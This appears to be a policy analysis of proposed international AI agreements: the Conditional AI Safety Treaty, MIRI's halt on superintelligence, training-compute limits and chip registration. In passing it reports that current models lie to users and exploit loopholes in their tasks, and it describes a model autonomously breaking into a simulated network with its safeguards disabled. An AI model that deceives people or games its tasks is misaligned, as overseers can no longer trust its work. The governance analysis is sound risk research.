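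Britain's AI Security Institute is better funded and still publishes, but it is a research organisation within a government department, not a regulator. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks, and reports that it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. To apply the treaty to a company based in Britain, ministers would need legal powers to act on the institute's findings.

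China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote in March 2025, although Barten's 2024 article had listed it as having one. They cite research that identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work, including the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Both also build AI models, so China would have to separate its testers from its developers or ask other countries to trust that they are separate enough. The treaty does not require institutes to be independent of government or industry.

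### Would the treaty have paused GPT-6.2 Astra?

A British test from November 2026 suggests how the trigger might work. The UK institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed.

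OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The UK institute said its results supported the rating, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

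The model would almost certainly have been above the treaty's threshold, since a threshold high enough to exclude it would cover hardly anyone. Malicious use is also among the risks that the institutes must consider. But the treaty calls for a pause only if the risk is unacceptable, and the case for that is weaker than the "Critical" rating suggests. The rating describes what a model can do, whereas risk also depends on who can use it and what obstacles they face. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect public use. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and reserved the more permissive version for vetted security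 users.

An institute could reasonably conclude from all this that the remaining risk was acceptable. A stricter one might reply that safeguards don't help if someone steals the weights and retrains the model. Loss of control is a separate question, because a test in which people tell a model to attack a network doesn't show whether it would attack one without being told to. OpenAI probably couldn't prove that the chance of this was below 0.002% a year, and the testers probably couldn't prove that it wasn't. The model would therefore have to wait if the burden of proof were on OpenAI, but development would continue if it were on the testers.

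The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it within days, and the institute published its results on 1 December. By then there was little development left to pause, and the treaty doesn't cover withdrawing a model after release. Under the treaty, audits during development should have raised the question of a pause earlier, when GPT-6 Astra showed similar abilities. A strict institute might have stopped that model, and OpenAI might then not have built its successor.

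OpenAI itself rated the model, chose the safeguards and decided to release it. Under the treaty, the decision would most likely have passed to the US government, acting on CAISSI's findings, because OpenAI is an American company. The British results would have been evidence, but Scholefield and colleagues don't explain what happens when two institutes disagree. The US government would be unlikely to sign a treaty that let Britain stop an American company. It would also have reason to clear the model, since the National Security Agency, which is in charge of part of its frontier AI policy, might well want a system this good at breaking into networks. A pause therefore looks unlikely, and China would have had to trust the findings of a small American office that no longer publishes its research.

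## A halt led by the United States and China: MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft would halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere, with no exception for a single shared laboratory. The halt would not need a failed safety test to trigger it, and it could last decades. The United States and China would have to start and enforce it.

### Why the halt has to be global

Scher and colleagues begin with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. They think developers are not on track to solve it before someone builds superintelligence. Nobody can set a model's goals by adjusting its weights by hand, and today's models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone, either to stop people from building a rival AI or as a side effect of pursuing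 something else.

It would not matter where anyone built superintelligence. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early draft of the agreement, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which do give their owner an advantage. The comparison also shows how strict the halt would have to be. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left. The world has survived those four failures, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive even one superintelligence.

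Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so a government needn't be sure of any of this to accept their argument. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI outperforms humans at every task. But a government that thinks the risk is far lower, or expects to control a superintelligence itself, would see the halt as giving up an enormous prize.

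They also reject pausing later, which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Stopping also becomes harder once a dangerous model exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

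Only the United States and China could start such a halt, because most frontier developers are based there. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow, some because they fear superintelligence and others because they want access to AI infrastructure or are threatened with sanctions.

MIRI admits that its plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The plan would also mean forgoing the benefits of better AI, risking leaks of sensitive information and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. In a talk, Scher put the market for ozone-depleting CFCs at the time of the Montreal Protocol at around $10 billion, and Nvidia's stock market value at $4 trillion. These figures compare the size of a market with the value of a company, but the Montreal Protocol clearly required much less of its members than MIRI's plan would.

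"Cedes" may still be too strong, since American companies would keep their existing models and the limits on research would slow anyone trying to match them. The United States would mainly lose the chance to extend its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly by picking up ideas from the leader. This help fades as the gap closes, so a paused leader in the model stays ahead for longer than its lead alone would suggest.

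### From a treaty to a path in stages

The draft that Scher presented in August 2025 had sixteen articles and allowed unmonitored clusters of up to eight H100-equivalents. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raised this to sixteen. Its first note advises governments against taking smaller steps first, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". The November 2025 report replaced the word "treaty" with "agreement" and added a path of small steps after all:

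| Stage | What happens | Who carries the duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | Washington and Beijing renounce some uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and research. | The United States and China, possibly with like-minded states |
| 2. Disclosure | Each tells the other once a year, in confidence, what its most consequential systems can do and where its data centres are. Each gives notice of major training runs. | The United States and China; some other states disclose voluntarily |
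| 3. Negotiation | The two lead talks on limits to training, chips and research, and test ways to check how chips are used. | Mainly the United States and China; others make safety commitments and invest in shared research |
| 4. Full agreement | The fifteen articles take effect. | All members |
| 5. Preparation | Researchers work on alignment, and governments on unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. | All members |
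| 6. Superintelligence | The world applies the solutions and develops superintelligence safely. | All members |

Scher and colleagues call this staged path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and note that arms control has usually advanced in steps. In the first three stages, the duties fall almost entirely on the leading states, but none of those duties stops a training run. The heavy burden comes all at once in the fourth stage, and none of the stages has a date.

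That fits badly with their case against waiting. It also gives states time to cheat. As Scher warned in the talk, a government that expects inspectors in a year might set up a secret data centre first. Still, neither government would accept the fourth stage today, and several years of disclosures would at least give each a record to check the other's later declarations against.

Later versions describe the path in less detail. MIRI's May 2026 summary shortens it and omits the final stage, in which the world develops superintelligence. The version Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) refers readers to the longer report for both the stages and the articles.

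### What researchers would have to stop

Limits on computation would not hold for long if research continued. The draft leaves sets of up to sixteen H100-equivalents unmonitored. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, one H100 could do the work of sixteen after

ln 16 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years.

An ordinary consumer computer, with a third to a tenth of an H100's capacity, would reach the same point one or two years later. Barnett cites estimates of progress as high as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the 2.5 years to about eight months. He concludes that a halt of more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. Progress can also jump with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

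Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Article VIII would nonetheless restrict four kinds of work:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation it needs;
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or otherwise get around the limits;
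- advances in the manufacture of AI chips and their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the agreement's technical body would classify each research activity as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue if the government monitored it and opened it to review. Banned research would have to stop, and no member could fund, teach, publish or host it, or supply controlled tools or chips for it. If a company in one country employed someone in a second to run banned experiments on chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop the work.

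The article doesn't assign the four kinds to the two classes. A government would therefore sign without knowing exactly what its scientists might lose, although it would have a representative in the division.

Research on particular applications would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities. The draft encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks. It is less clear about techniques for improving a finished model's performance. Its definition of frontier methods excludes prompting, which doesn't change a model's weights, but the commentary on Article VIII lists better inference algorithms among the advances to ban. The division could also extend the restrictions to other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

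The November report tightened the rules with a whitelist of approved techniques, which the website version's definitions lack. Any training run large enough to require monitoring could use only techniques on the list. The technical body would have to approve a new method before such a run could use it, and finding an unapproved method in one would suggest that someone had done restricted research.

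Each country would also need penalties severe enough to deter its researchers. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works. A ban on AI research would probably face a similar free-speech challenge, so the United States would bear a legal burden that China would largely avoid.

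### Where the researchers and chip designers are

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model.

Three months earlier, Scher had put the technical staff at only 1,000 or 2,000. The newer estimate starts from the 2,708 contributors named for six models: 470 at OpenAI, 1,135 at Google, 559 at Meta, and 544 across the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Scher and colleagues then allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail to count.

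About 80% of the listed contributors worked on American companies' models. This measure is crude because companies credit people differently and some staff work abroad, but adding Anthropic and xAI would only raise the American share. The ban on training research would therefore affect the most people in the United States, far fewer in China, and few in most other states.

The chip restrictions would spread the burden more widely. Scher and colleagues count roughly 900,000 employees at ten major hardware companies, including about 438,000 at TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML, which are based in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The American companies on the list employ 230,000 people and the Chinese ones 228,000. Most of these employees do no research on AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suspect that there are only a few thousand crucial researchers. But the businesses of TSMC and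 ASML depend on improving their technology with each generation, and Article VIII would ban that work for AI chips or put it under international review.

Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), he guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would turn the 2.5 years calculated above into 25. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the people who carried on might be unusually able or determined. They might also need few chips. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading open models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, although many ideas that work in small experiments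 fail at larger scale.

AI systems that do the research themselves are a bigger threat to the ban. The November report lets companies keep running existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when any agreement took effect. Copies of a model are much harder to find than people. If AI did this research, governments would have to control what finished models do as well as what a few thousand researchers do, and the leading states could lose much of the freedom the draft leaves them.

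### How the halt might end

The agreement would have unlimited duration. Its articles do not cover how the halt might end, but Scher and colleagues suggest four possible conditions in their report: an alignment field with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before ending the halt.

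The IASEAI paper keeps these conditions and cites a public statement from late 2025 that also calls for "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence. The May 2026 summary lists no conditions.

Some critics say this isn't a real exit plan. Several of them prefer Plan A, from the AI Futures Project. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it as a US–China deal to pause software progress at the brink of an intelligence explosion, when AI would start to improve AI very rapidly. Supporters of Plan A want safety researchers to study the most capable models that people can still control, and to get help from them. They think MIRI's halt would slow this work, and say that long halts often broke down in their war games.

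Defenders of MIRI's draft reply that nobody can usefully specify now what evidence would justify relaxing the rules, and that the governing body could relax them once researchers had made a credible case for safety. Researchers could ask for more computation if they needed it, and the draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations. Critics answer that a body that approves larger models on such evidence would be running something close to Plan A. In that case, the two sides differ mainly over how capable AI should become before the long wait. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGI could solve alignment quickly, or that people could trust it to try. Forethought compares Plan A to halting a fire at the city gates and then building with dry tinder, because if control failed later, the intelligence explosion would be much faster.

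The defenders are right that a detailed exit plan would be guesswork. The requirement for years of success is harder to defend, because methods that work on models below the training limit might fail on a superintelligence. The draft also doesn't specify whose consensus counts. Since both the United States and China would have to approve a change, either could prolong the halt, and the other members could not end it.

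The halt might not last long enough for any of these conditions to matter. In Gan's model, growing computing power lets a cheater catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds for only 18.9 months. Matching safety research that each side can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures are illustrative, and MIRI's draft would slow the catching up by restricting research and allowing limits on chip production. But it would have to slow it a great deal for the halt to last decades. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

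## Training limits: which states would have to stop

Most drafts that give a figure for a training ban set it at 10^24 FLOP, a small fraction of what the largest American runs use. The United States would have to cut back the most, but developers in China and several other countries have also exceeded that limit.

### The limits side by side

The table includes two other proposals for comparison, with figures from Scholefield and colleagues. One is the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a plan by Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*. The other is from PauseAI, a campaign group.

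| Proposal | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti–Wasil treaty | 10^21 FLOP | States regulate development and use |
| | 10^24 FLOP | States ban development, possession and use |
| MAGIC | 10^24 FLOP | Only the joint laboratory may train |
| *A Narrow Path* | Very large runs | Developers need a licence |
| | Any size | States ban certain abilities |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Institutes decide | Developers face audits, and must pause if the risk is unacceptable |
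| MIRI's draft | 10^22 FLOP | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| | 10^23 FLOP | States ban post-training |
| | 10^24 FLOP | States ban all training |
| TAISC | 10^23 FLOP | Only a joint laboratory may train |
| | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Nobody may train |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP | Regulators test for dangerous abilities before development continues |

TAISC sets the lowest limit on national projects, 10^23, but its joint laboratory could use up to 250 times as much compute, beyond which training would be banned without exceptions. MAGIC has no such upper limit. Miotti and Wasil add a second, lower threshold to it, set at 10^21 in their treaty, above which companies would have to convince regulators that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.

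The absolute bans in *A Narrow Path* apply to abilities. Under the rules in ControlAI's brief, an AI that surpassed humans in general tasks would be illegal whether it took 10^26 FLOP to train or 10^22. A rule like this doesn't go out of date when training methods improve, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that limits on abilities would be ideal, but that the agreement uses FLOP because a model found to have crossed an ability limit might already be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before training starts.

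Some proposals set much higher limits. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human gives 10^27 FLOP as an example, a thousand times the threshold in MIRI's ban. The US government would start by asking every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed the limit. It would then urge other countries to follow, and could lift the pause if they refused.

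Existing laws also set higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk from 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26, including later fine-tuning. Both laws impose extra duties on developers above these thresholds but don't ban training. A reader of MIRI's post warned that policymakers might dismiss a ban at 10^24 because their own rules don't count such models as frontier. The same reader thought that legislators had chosen their figures for political feasibility, and that someone still needed to argue for a lower threshold on safety grounds.

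The drafts also count differently. Computers can do arithmetic at several levels of precision, and lower precision is faster. The Miotti–Wasil treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic, with about 3 × 10^24 operations. If four 8-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation, the total is

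3 × 10^24 ÷ 4 = 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP,

and the run is legal. Scher and colleagues count either the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. By that rule V3 used three times the permitted amount. A negotiator who looked only at the two caps would think they were identical.

### Who has trained above the lines

Most available figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. The table below uses its estimates for Grok 4, Mistral Large 2, gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1. The totals for the other models are rough estimates, calculated from the sizes their developers published at six operations per weight per token. Qwen3 uses only some of its weights for each token, so only those count.

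| Model | Country | Approximate FLOP | Times the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | United States | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | United States | 4 × 10^25 | 40 |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | France | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Switzerland | 6 × 10^24 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | United States | 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | China | 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
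| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | China | 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | United Arab Emirates | 4 × 10^24 | 4 |

These examples are not a full ranking, and they end in 2025 because companies rarely publish such figures for their newest models. Some Chinese companies disclosed too little even then, and their largest runs were probably bigger than the two listed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. If growth has continued at that rate since Grok 4, the largest American run now uses around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and even Aguirre's limit would stop it.

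A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would affect many states besides the leading ones. France would have to stop training models of this size, as would the Swiss universities behind Apertus, a fully open public model, and the government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi that built Falcon 180B. None of these countries is close to building superintelligence, but all of them have already trained models that the ban would prohibit.

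Of the developers in the table, a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would affect only Mistral and two American companies. A limit of 2.5 × 10^25 would affect only the two American companies. Raising the limit therefore helps the followers and leaves the United States with a larger share of the burden, at least until Chinese developers reach the new limit. In 2025, a limit of 10^25 would have let DeepSeek double the size of its training runs but required xAI to cut its own by a factor of 50.

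A cap below the largest training runs of both the United States and China would end the American advantage in scale, whether it is set at 10^24 or 10^22, because new models from either country could be only as large as the cap. Lowering the cap further would mainly make China and everyone else give up more, which gives Washington an odd reason to prefer a low number. American companies would still lose the most in absolute terms, and they would probably oppose each tenfold reduction.

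### What the same number takes from a follower

A country that has never trained a model above 10^24 FLOP would not have to stop anything today under the ban, but it could no longer advance the way the leaders did. MIRI estimates that a run near its strict limit costs around a million dollars, which most governments could afford if they had the staff and could rent the chips. Only a handful of companies can pay for runs above 10^27 FLOP, so a cap at that level would take fewer real opportunities from followers than the low limits would.

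Cost also shows how far down the lighter duties reach. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, one of 10^22 costs about ten thousand. Above that level, a developer under MIRI's draft would have to submit all its training code and data and wait for approval. A model with a billion weights trained on 1.7 trillion tokens would already qualify:

6 × 10^9 × (1.7 × 10^12) ≈ 10^22 FLOP.

Many universities and small companies could train a model at MIRI's lower threshold. The Miotti–Wasil treaty starts at a tenth of that computation, or about a thousand dollars' worth, but leaves each government to write its own regulations for such models. Hobbyists would rarely cross MIRI's lower threshold by accident, but a national laboratory in a follower state would cross it routinely.

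A developer can still do a good deal under 10^24 FLOP. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, matching DeepSeek-R1 today takes roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eighth of what it took at the start of 2025. A follower could then build its own model of that standard without breaking the limit. MIRI's draft also lets the agreement's technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, and some of these could exceed 10^24 FLOP. The follower would, however, give up any chance of building a general-purpose model near the 2026 frontier.

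MIRI could have spared followers much of this by setting the limit just below the frontier. It set the limit lower as a safety margin, because nobody knows how much computation it would take to build superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right decision is to brake hard. It says that today's frontier models aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense and that the dangerous level is, with luck, some way above them. Someone worried mainly about unemployment might want an even lower limit, because small gains in ability could still eliminate many jobs.

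The margin depends on two gambles, both of which MIRI acknowledges. The first is that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data available when the agreement begins. The second is that nobody could do it with 10^22 FLOP using methods from illegal research afterwards. A reader of the post thought that even 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which one H100 could perform in just over a day at its theoretical maximum speed. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the reader wanted a plan that didn't depend on one. I see no way to rule out that 10^20 FLOP is enough, but that possibility counts against every limit in the table, and the higher limits leave even less margin.

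### What happens to models that already exist

Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft lets people keep using all of them. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, and no government could find and delete every copy. Governments can more easily prevent large changes to the models, since those take a lot of computation. The draft therefore treats any further training of an old model as post-training and bans it above 10^23 FLOP.

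That still allows substantial adaptation. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so a developer could continue its training on about

10^23 ÷ (6 × 3.7 × 10^10) ≈ 450 billion tokens.

This would be enough to improve the model considerably in a national language, though training on more than about 45 billion tokens would need approval. A larger change in ability might exceed the draft's limit. DeepSeek made R1, which reasons through problems at length before answering, by post-training V3. Scher and colleagues give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1. These figures are rounded, so the difference between them is imprecise, but it suggests that turning V3 into R1 took more than 10^23 FLOP. Under the draft, DeepSeek could probably have kept V3 but not turned it into R1.

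The text limits each post-training run but does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count toward a single total. A company might ask to do ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, and whoever approved them would have to notice that they total 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The other drafts differ mainly in how much they ask of a company that is already selling a large model:

- The Miotti–Wasil treaty would make the company switch the model off. If the weights were open, states would also have to pursue everyone who had a copy.
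- MAGIC's moratorium concerns new development. Officials could withdraw a released model in an emergency, and Miotti and Wasil suggest practising this by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.
- *A Narrow Path* would forbid deployment without a safety case. An existing model would presumably need one to stay on the market.
- The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would only pause development, which leaves finished models alone.

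Only the first of these would remove the leaders' accumulated advantage, and it would also remove the open models that followers rely on. MIRI's exemption leaves both in place. A country without a frontier company could keep running DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B on its own machines, but it could use the best American models only as long as their owners allowed it. A training limit also wouldn't stop those owners from getting more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question.

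Scher and colleagues compare their limit with two older agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but both sides kept the larger bombs they had already built because the treaty limited only tests. In its treatment of existing models, MIRI's draft is much closer to the 1974 treaty. Governments may find this easier to accept, but it gives states that are behind good reason to complain.

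The exemption covers every model created before the agreement enters into force, which MIRI imagined would happen one or two years after its post. A company that expected the ban would have a strong incentive to finish its largest training run first. At 4.5-fold growth a year, runs could become about twenty times larger in two years. The leading states have the chips to use this delay and most others don't, so the negotiations could widen the gap that the agreement then preserves. Exempting only models that existed when talks began would remove most of this incentive. Developers would then have to disclose what they had trained by that date.

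### How falling costs change who is bound

As training methods improve, any fixed limit allows more capable models each year. The threefold annual gain that Scher and colleagues cite comes from research published in 2024, and MIRI has since said that newer data show a much faster trend. Barnett's highest estimate is sixtyfold, which would lead to a very different treaty.

Suppose first that the limit stays at 10^24 and methods continue to improve threefold a year. A legal run would match what Grok 4 achieved with 5 × 10^26 FLOP after

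ln 500 / ln 3 ≈ 5.7 years.

Under a fixed cap, the leaders would give up less each year, and followers could reach the old frontier at about the same time as the leaders. This makes a fixed cap fairly good for followers, but anyone who fears superintelligence would see it as a slow failure, because the frontier would then begin to advance again.

Governments could lower the limit so that the best legal model never becomes more capable. The table shows how long a developer whose largest runs use 10^22 FLOP could then continue before those runs exceeded the limit.

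| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for the limit to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The ban would apply to the leaders from the first day, and their later cuts would be small by comparison. As the limit fell, it would also reach developers who had always been well under it, even if their training runs had not grown. A government in a follower state could sign believing that the agreement left its industry alone, then find a few years later that it had agreed to give up most of that industry.

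According to Scholefield and colleagues, some researchers want governments to revise such limits every couple of months, far more often than the yearly review in the Miotti–Wasil treaty. Choosing the new limit is harder. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who mention 10^25 FLOP as a possible initial ceiling, suggest using a broad set of ability tests. Whenever a model reached a given score with less computation than the previous best, regulators would lower the limit accordingly. They don't trust such tests to detect danger directly, since a model can fail in ways nobody thought to test, but measuring progress is easier. The tests are still imprecise, so they want a substantial safety margin.

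This rule would place the burden on followers in small, visible steps, which is better than a sudden cut. It could also restrict them because of someone else's discovery. If an American laboratory found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, the limit might fall tenfold even for a university in Nairobi that didn't know about the method. MIRI's research restrictions are meant to prevent this by keeping training methods from improving much. If they worked, the limit could stay the same, and followers would have a direct interest in researchers in the leading states stopping this work.

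### A limit on prediction instead of computation

An agreement could instead limit how well a model predicts text. A common measure of this is perplexity.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To find its perplexity on a passage, one takes the probability p that it gave to each token that actually followed, averages −ln p over the whole passage, and raises e to that power:

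perplexity = e^(average of −ln p).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better prediction lowers perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Unlike FLOP, this measure accounts for better training methods. A company that reached the same perplexity with a tenth of the computation would still hit the same limit. Developers can also forecast the result of a large run fairly well from smaller ones, before the model is finished. But, as MIRI points out, the forecasts assume that methods and data stay the same, and both are now improving quickly. MIRI also considers the underlying prediction score meaningless until someone connects it to what a model can do in the real world. A slightly lower perplexity might mean a bit more fluency, or it might mean the ability to plan a cyberattack.

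Perplexity also misses much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became far more dangerous. MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so its FLOP limits would at least cover large runs of it.

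For followers, the main difference from a FLOP limit is that this limit wouldn't change when training methods improved. A university wouldn't lose permission to train a model because someone elsewhere had found a way to do it with less compute. But if the limit were below the leaders' existing models, better methods would no longer help followers match those models at predicting text, whereas they would under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP.

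## Chips and chip production: who must register, move or switch off hardware

Of the four drafts, only MIRI's would require states to gather the AI chips they already have, though the owners could keep them. Its Articles V to VII cover where the chips are, when they must be off and how many new ones factories may make. The United States would have by far the most hardware to declare, but small owners in every country would have to do much of the moving.

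### Registering and moving chips

The duties apply to covered chip clusters, which are linked or co-located sets of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are just within the limit, and adding a third would make all three a covered cluster. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each member must find every such cluster in its jurisdiction, move it into a facility declared to the agreement's technical body, and submit a register. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Members must update it at least every 90 days.

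From then on, a member must give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any AI chips, even within its own borders. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, because someone might otherwise repair them and use them secretly. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for the register, since its members gave one another inventories of their large warships. That treaty also made members scrap ships, but the draft doesn't require them to scrap chips.

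Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, in private hands, once they had monitoring equipment and better security. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move to larger sites, though their owners could still use them remotely. Governments might buy some chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips early. If the American government seized chips, the Fifth Amendment would require it to compensate the owners.

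Amazon would probably have to admit inspectors to its data centres, while a university with a few racks in the basement would lose that hardware. A country with many small clusters and no large, secure data centre might have to build one before it could bring its chips together, and 120 days is a short time to do that. Scher and colleagues expect that finding large data centres would take only days or weeks, but that bringing chips together could take longer.

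### Why the line is at sixteen chips

The limit of sixteen follows from the training limits. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training that achieves half the theoretical speed, which brings the figure back to 9.9 × 10^14. Sixteen chips then perform

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.

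To reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, they need

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

Reaching the banned level of 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about two years. With 16-bit arithmetic at the same efficiency, both times double. Someone with sixteen undeclared chips could therefore train a model that should have been monitored, but would need years to train a banned one.

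An appendix to the draft sets out a phased timetable for registering clusters, with the largest first. The deadlines turn out to be close to the time a cluster of each size would need to finish a banned run:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
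| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This order is sensible, but it doesn't fit Article V, which gives states 120 days for clusters of every size. The appendix is probably more realistic. Scher and colleagues think a site with 10,000 chips is fairly easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They set the threshold at sixteen partly because a lower number would be even harder to enforce, though they say the technical body might have to reduce it to eight.

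The sixteen-chip threshold has to protect a training limit of 10^24 FLOP, and people can combine small clusters. Ten sets of sixteen chips would reach that limit in about 73 days if they could train one model together efficiently. The draft forbids linking them for this purpose, but inspectors can't check sets they don't know exist. One reader thought the threshold was already too strict, because a single sixteen-chip cluster would need almost 2,000 years to match Grok 4's training run, and runs that large had caused no catastrophe.

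### Switching chips off and limiting new ones

Article VII requires owners to switch off their chips if the technical body can't get enough assurance that the chips aren't being used for something forbidden, even if the owners have done nothing wrong. Inspectors or approved devices must confirm that the chips stay off. The technical body can also let chips keep running with restrictions, such as slower connections between them so that they can run finished models but can't easily train new ones.

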